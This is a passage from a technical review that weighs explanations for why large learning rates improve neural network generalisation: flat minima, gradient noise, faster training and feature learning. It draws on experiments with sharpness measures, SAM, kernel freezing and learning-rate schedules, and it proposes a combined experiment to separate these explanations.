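| Dropout raised from 0 to 0.2 | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Dropout of 0.7 instead of 0.1 | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added, at high rates | About the same at most rates | Rises |

The SAM rows are the most useful for testing the flat-minima view because the learning rate stays fixed and only the sharpness penalty changes. If lower λ were enough to improve generalisation, SAM should have helped at both batch sizes.

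In networks with batch normalisation, higher learning rates improved accuracy even with batches of 5,000. SAM did too, though that result comes from one run per setting. So in at least one common kind of network, much of the gain remains when most of the noise is removed. Some noise was left in all of these runs, because a batch of 5,000 is only a tenth of the training set.

The experiments have other weaknesses. Kaur and colleagues matched training accuracy rather than training loss, and they report only test accuracy. They also measured only the top eigenvalue, so another measure of flatness might predict generalization better. Qiao and Wang point out that under logistic loss, a large learning rate can lower λ by making the function smoother or just by making its predictions more confident.

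### Sharpness across hundreds of models

A defender of flat minima could object that λ is the wrong measure because rescaling the layers changes it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness, which avoids this problem. It is the largest rise in training loss when each weight wᵢ may move by at most ρ|wᵢ|, for a small ρ. If one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold, the permitted movements scale with them and adaptive sharpness stays the same.

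Researchers looked for a rank correlation between sharpness and test error using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.30 therefore means the measures agree on 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Models | How they differ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Weight decay, augmentation, dropout and others | Correlation near zero or negative; test errors from 21.8% to 37.2% |
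| 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, number of epochs and others | No useful prediction of ImageNet error; flatter models worse on shifted images |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | τ at most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | τ of 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
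| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | τ as low as −0.68 |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and BERT is an older language model. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only CIFAR-10 networks with at most 1% training error, so a poor fit to the training data doesn't explain the weak correlations. Many of the transformers had the same test error although their sharpness differed by a factor of ten.

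Higher learning rates did give flatter networks, especially among runs with the same augmentation. Within such groups of ResNets, flatter networks also had clearly lower test error. Most studies of large learning rates make this same comparison, which may be why their results seem to support the flat-minima view so well. But the learning rate could lower both sharpness and error without either affecting the other. Sharpness seems to follow the learning rate whether or not a higher rate helps. Among the fine-tuned CLIP models, higher rates went with higher error on shifted images, probably because they disturbed features that the model had learned from a much larger dataset.

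The paper uses a small example to show why no single measure of sharpness is likely to work everywhere. The example is a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average-case version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the worst-case version equals the largest absolute coefficient. Coefficients of (3, 0, 0) have a sum of 3 and a maximum of 3, while (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) has a sum of 4.5 and a maximum of 1.5. The average-case version therefore ranks the first predictor as flatter, while the worst-case version favours the second. Which predictor generalises better depends on whether the true coefficients are mostly zero.

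### Newer tests of flatness

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) changes flatness directly, using a measure called relative flatness. Training with a penalty that pushed networks away from flat minima consistently delayed generalisation, so that test performance improved only long after the networks had fitted the training data. Encouraging flatter minima did not substantially improve generalisation. The paper concludes that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation. This would fit the SAM results above, where extra flatness often gave no benefit. It is harder to reconcile with the regularised networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, which were often both sharper and better at generalising, although the measures differ. A penalty against flatness may also hinder learning for other reasons.

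*Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) replaces the top eigenvalue with a soft rank of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably. The paper shows that, for well-calibrated networks that meet a further condition on their errors and confidence, the soft rank captures the expected generalisation gap as the number of examples grows. It stays reliable for other models that are not too overconfident. Even if soft rank is the right measure, it does not support the simple argument about step size, because the stability limit caps the largest eigenvalue, and a network could meet that cap with as many curved directions as before.

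Flatness may also correlate with generalisation because flat solutions sometimes have another property that helps. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) gives the example of a matrix-recovery problem in which the flattest solutions also have the smallest nuclear norm, and minimising that norm favours simple matrices. The paper argues that, in general, training is biased towards both small norms and low sharpness, and that the learning rate sets the balance between them. A larger rate could then help or harm, depending on which bias suits the task.

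In two experiments from 2026, solutions became flatter but performed worse as the learning rate rose. Ahmed and colleagues trained networks with batches of 128 and measured a form of sharpness that accounts for the shape of the gradient noise. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 80.7% at a learning rate of 0.01 to 60.9% at 0.1, while sharpness kept falling. They attribute the drop in accuracy to a learning rate too high for the optimiser to reach a good solution. They ran only one seed per setting.

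That explanation doesn't apply to the recurrent networks in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, because they had almost reached the lowest possible training loss. The paper also distinguishes between showing that large steps make training more likely to reach certain minima and showing that those minima are better. Much of the literature skips this distinction, but both are needed to show that large steps regularise the network.

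### Freezing the kernel after ten steps

The fourth column of the table rests mainly on the small experiment in which Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced a network trained on 512 digits with its linear approximation after ten steps. If θ₁₀ stands for the weights at that point and f₁₀ for the network's output there, the linear model is

f_lin(x) = f₁₀(x) + ∇f₁₀(x)·(θ − θ₁₀).

When the network is linearized at step 10, its parameters θ keep training but its tangent kernel stays fixed at Θ₁₀. This linearized model matched the full network's test accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, whereas a model linearized at initialization diverges above 2/λ₀.

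The final predictions of a linear model don't depend on its learning rate, so the rate can affect the result only through the kernel and outputs produced by the first ten steps. For rates up to 4/λ₀, any effect of the large rate on test accuracy therefore came from those steps. This is evidence against any explanation in which the benefit builds up slowly over training, at least for this network.

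The experiment can't show which change in the kernel mattered. Suppose the two leading eigenvalues were 8 and 1 at the start and 2 and 1 after the catapult. The curvature has fallen by a factor of four, so the flat-minima view could explain the result. But the features view could explain it too, because the kernel has also changed shape: the ratio of the two eigenvalues has fallen from 8 to 2, and the eigenvectors may have rotated.

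A further control could test whether the improvement in test loss comes from the flattened spectrum or the new eigenvectors. One could compute the kernel over training and test inputs together, before and after the catapult, then build one hybrid kernel with the old eigenvectors and new eigenvalues, and another with the new eigenvectors and old eigenvalues. If the first hybrid reproduced the improvement, the flattened spectrum would be responsible. If only the second did, the new eigenvectors would be responsible.

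The first ten steps do not account for the largest gains, which came near 12/λ₀, where the frozen model no longer kept up.

### When a useful kernel forms

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, replaced it with its linear approximation after a chosen number of epochs, which froze the kernel, and trained the linear model from there. Freezing the kernel after three or four epochs instead of at the start cut the error at least threefold. To match a network trained in full for 200 epochs, they had to wait 30 to 90 epochs before freezing the kernel.

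Their measure of distance between kernels ignores overall scale and also changed fastest in the first few epochs, so the kernel's shape was changing, not just its scale. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that, in a small convolutional network, the kernel's 50 leading eigenvectors captured more and more of the training labels as training went on.

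These results don't prove that the large steps caused the kernel to improve. Fort and colleagues also took networks from each point in training and continued training them normally at a very low learning rate. Networks taken from the first few epochs still did better than the linear models, so a network can keep learning useful features without large steps.

The emphasis on the first epochs may also come partly from how people plot the results. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) plots the kernel's performance against training time on logarithmic axes, so epochs 1 to 4 take up as much width as epochs 25 to 100. On that scale the kernel improves at about the same rate through most of training, with no sign of a special early phase.

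### Large steps early or late

Ren, Ma and Ying (2024) found in *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay* that the timing of a later drop in the learning rate affects test loss. The timing should matter little if the early change in the kernel fully explained the benefit of a large learning rate. They trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 at a learning rate of 0.1 for 1,000 epochs. From epoch 200 onwards, they repeatedly copied the network, lowered the copy's learning rate to 0.01, and trained it for another 1,000 epochs.

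Moving the learning-rate drop later than about epoch 500 hardly affected the copies' training loss, but test loss kept improving the later the drop came. This is some evidence against the faster-training explanation, although the copies did not receive equal training. Measured as learning rate times epochs, physical time is 30 for a drop at epoch 200 (200 × 0.1 + 1,000 × 0.01) and 110 for a drop at epoch 1,000. But the extra time did not lower the training loss.

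Ren and colleagues explain the result with the model f(x) = ‖w‖^γ w·x, where γ grows with depth. The model has more weights than training examples, so many choices of w fit the data perfectly. With a single weight and γ = 1, the coefficient of x is w|w|, whose slope is 2|w|, and the curvature of the loss at a solution is proportional to w². Solutions with small weights are therefore flatter. Ren and colleagues prove that, with high probability, noisy training at a large learning rate η drifts along the set of solutions until it is near the one with the smallest norm, in a time proportional to 1/η. Noise, flatness and small norms all play a part, and the small norm brings the solution close to the best test loss.

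Leclerc and Madry (2020), in *The Two Regimes of Deep Network Training*, also divide training into a large-step stage and a small-step stage. They trained a VGG-13 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs at rates of 0.1 and 0.001. Networks trained only at low rates generalised poorly, even though the low rate reached a training loss of 0.0003 about twice as fast as the high rate. Faster training therefore can't be the reason that large steps help here. A two-stage schedule, with a high rate and no momentum followed by a low rate and strong momentum, matched or beat the usual three-stage schedule on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for at least one choice of switching time.

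Leclerc and Madry report that test accuracy depends on step size in a similar way with full gradients. This is only weak evidence against the noise view, because these runs also lasted 50 epochs. With one update per epoch, that is only 50 steps, and a run with a small learning rate would barely have moved from its initialization.

*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) places more importance on the start of training. It tracks the effective learning rate, η divided by the squared norm of the weights, in networks that apply weight decay at different times. Generalisation had a correlation of 0.96 with the initial effective rate and 0.85 with the final one. Both correlations are high, and the small difference between them is only weak evidence that the initial rate matters more.

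Large steps can also help when they come only at the end of training. In the runs of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, fine-tuning at a much higher rate could make up for starting at a small one. Together, these studies suggest that the benefit doesn't arise at any single point in training. A catapult in a wide full-batch network ends within a few steps, while the drift that Ren and colleagues describe takes hundreds of epochs.

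### Which claims can hold together

Lower curvature and better features can occur together. Zhu and colleagues saw both after repeated catapults, and the solvable network shows how one mechanism can produce both. Its output depends on u·v, but its curvature depends on |u|² + |v|². If u = (1, 3) and v = (1, 0), changing the 3 to 0 leaves the output the same but reduces |u|² + |v|² from 11 to 2. Lewkowycz and colleagues show that a catapult lowers the curvature by shrinking such mismatched parts of the weights. They suggest that this may help generalisation directly, by making the output less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the activations.

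The noise explanation is also compatible with the curvature explanation, because small batches make instability more common and instability lowers curvature. The speed explanation is compatible with all the others, because a high learning rate can shorten training and also change the solution it reaches.

The stronger versions do conflict with the evidence, and with each other:

- **Lower λ is enough.** The large-batch runs of Kaur and colleagues contradict this, as does the plain convolutional network whose curvature had no correlation with its accuracy.
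- **Only the ratio η/B matters.** This holds in the small-batch experiments of Kaur and colleagues, but not in full-batch training on the digits, and repeating each batch at a lower rate did not recover the lost accuracy.
- **Large steps only train faster.** Equal or lower training loss went with worse test results in the runs of Ren and colleagues, in those of Leclerc and Madry, and in the Wide ResNets.
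- **The first steps decide everything.** This works up to 4/λ₀ on 512 digits, but it can't explain why later drops in the rate gave lower test loss on CIFAR-10.

The features view is missing from this list mainly because it is harder to test. The measures used to test it tend to improve whenever the network does.

### The missing experiment

Each study above changes only one or two factors, and the other factors differ between papers. A decisive experiment would vary the learning rate, batch size, curvature penalty, width and parametrisation together, using the same kind of network and the same data. Five learning rates from 0.5/λ₀ to 12/λ₀, three batch sizes including the full training set, three penalty strengths, three widths and two parametrisations make 270 combinations, or 1,350 runs with five seeds each. That is a large number of runs, but Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 400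 networks on CIFAR-10 for one part of their study.

To compare runs at equal training loss, an experiment would have to finish every run at the same small learning rate, because runs above the convergence threshold hover at a positive loss. Curvature often rises again after the learning rate drops, so the experiment would need to measure it before and after the drop. Matching runs at two loss levels, say 0.1 and 0.001, would also show whether an apparent gain comes only from which errors remain at a given moment.

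The most informative test of the curvature explanation compares a large-rate run with a small-rate run whose penalty holds the curvature λ at the same level. If flat minima explain the improvement, the two runs should have about the same test loss. Plain full-batch gradient descent can't combine a large rate with high curvature, because training would be unstable. Instead, one can train at the large rate, switch to a small one, and then raise the curvature while keeping the training loss fixed. If the test loss hardly changes, the low curvature was a by-product of the large rate rather than the cause of the improvement.

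Varying the width and parametrisation would test whether large learning rates improve test loss by making the network learn features. In the neural tangent parametrisation, a wide network trained at a small learning rate stays close to its initial kernel, so large rates should help more as width grows. In the maximal-update parametrisation, the network learns features even at small rates, so most of the gain from large rates should disappear. If the gain were the same in both parametrisations, feature learning would be a poor explanation for it.

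Experiments should report test loss alongside accuracy, preferably both before and after dividing all the outputs by a constant chosen on separate validation data. This division corrects the overall confidence without changing any classification. It therefore removes differences in test loss that come from overall confidence, and any difference that remains reflects better predictions.

The networks would have to be trained for many passes over the same data, because in single-pass training, networks with equal training loss would also have equal test loss.
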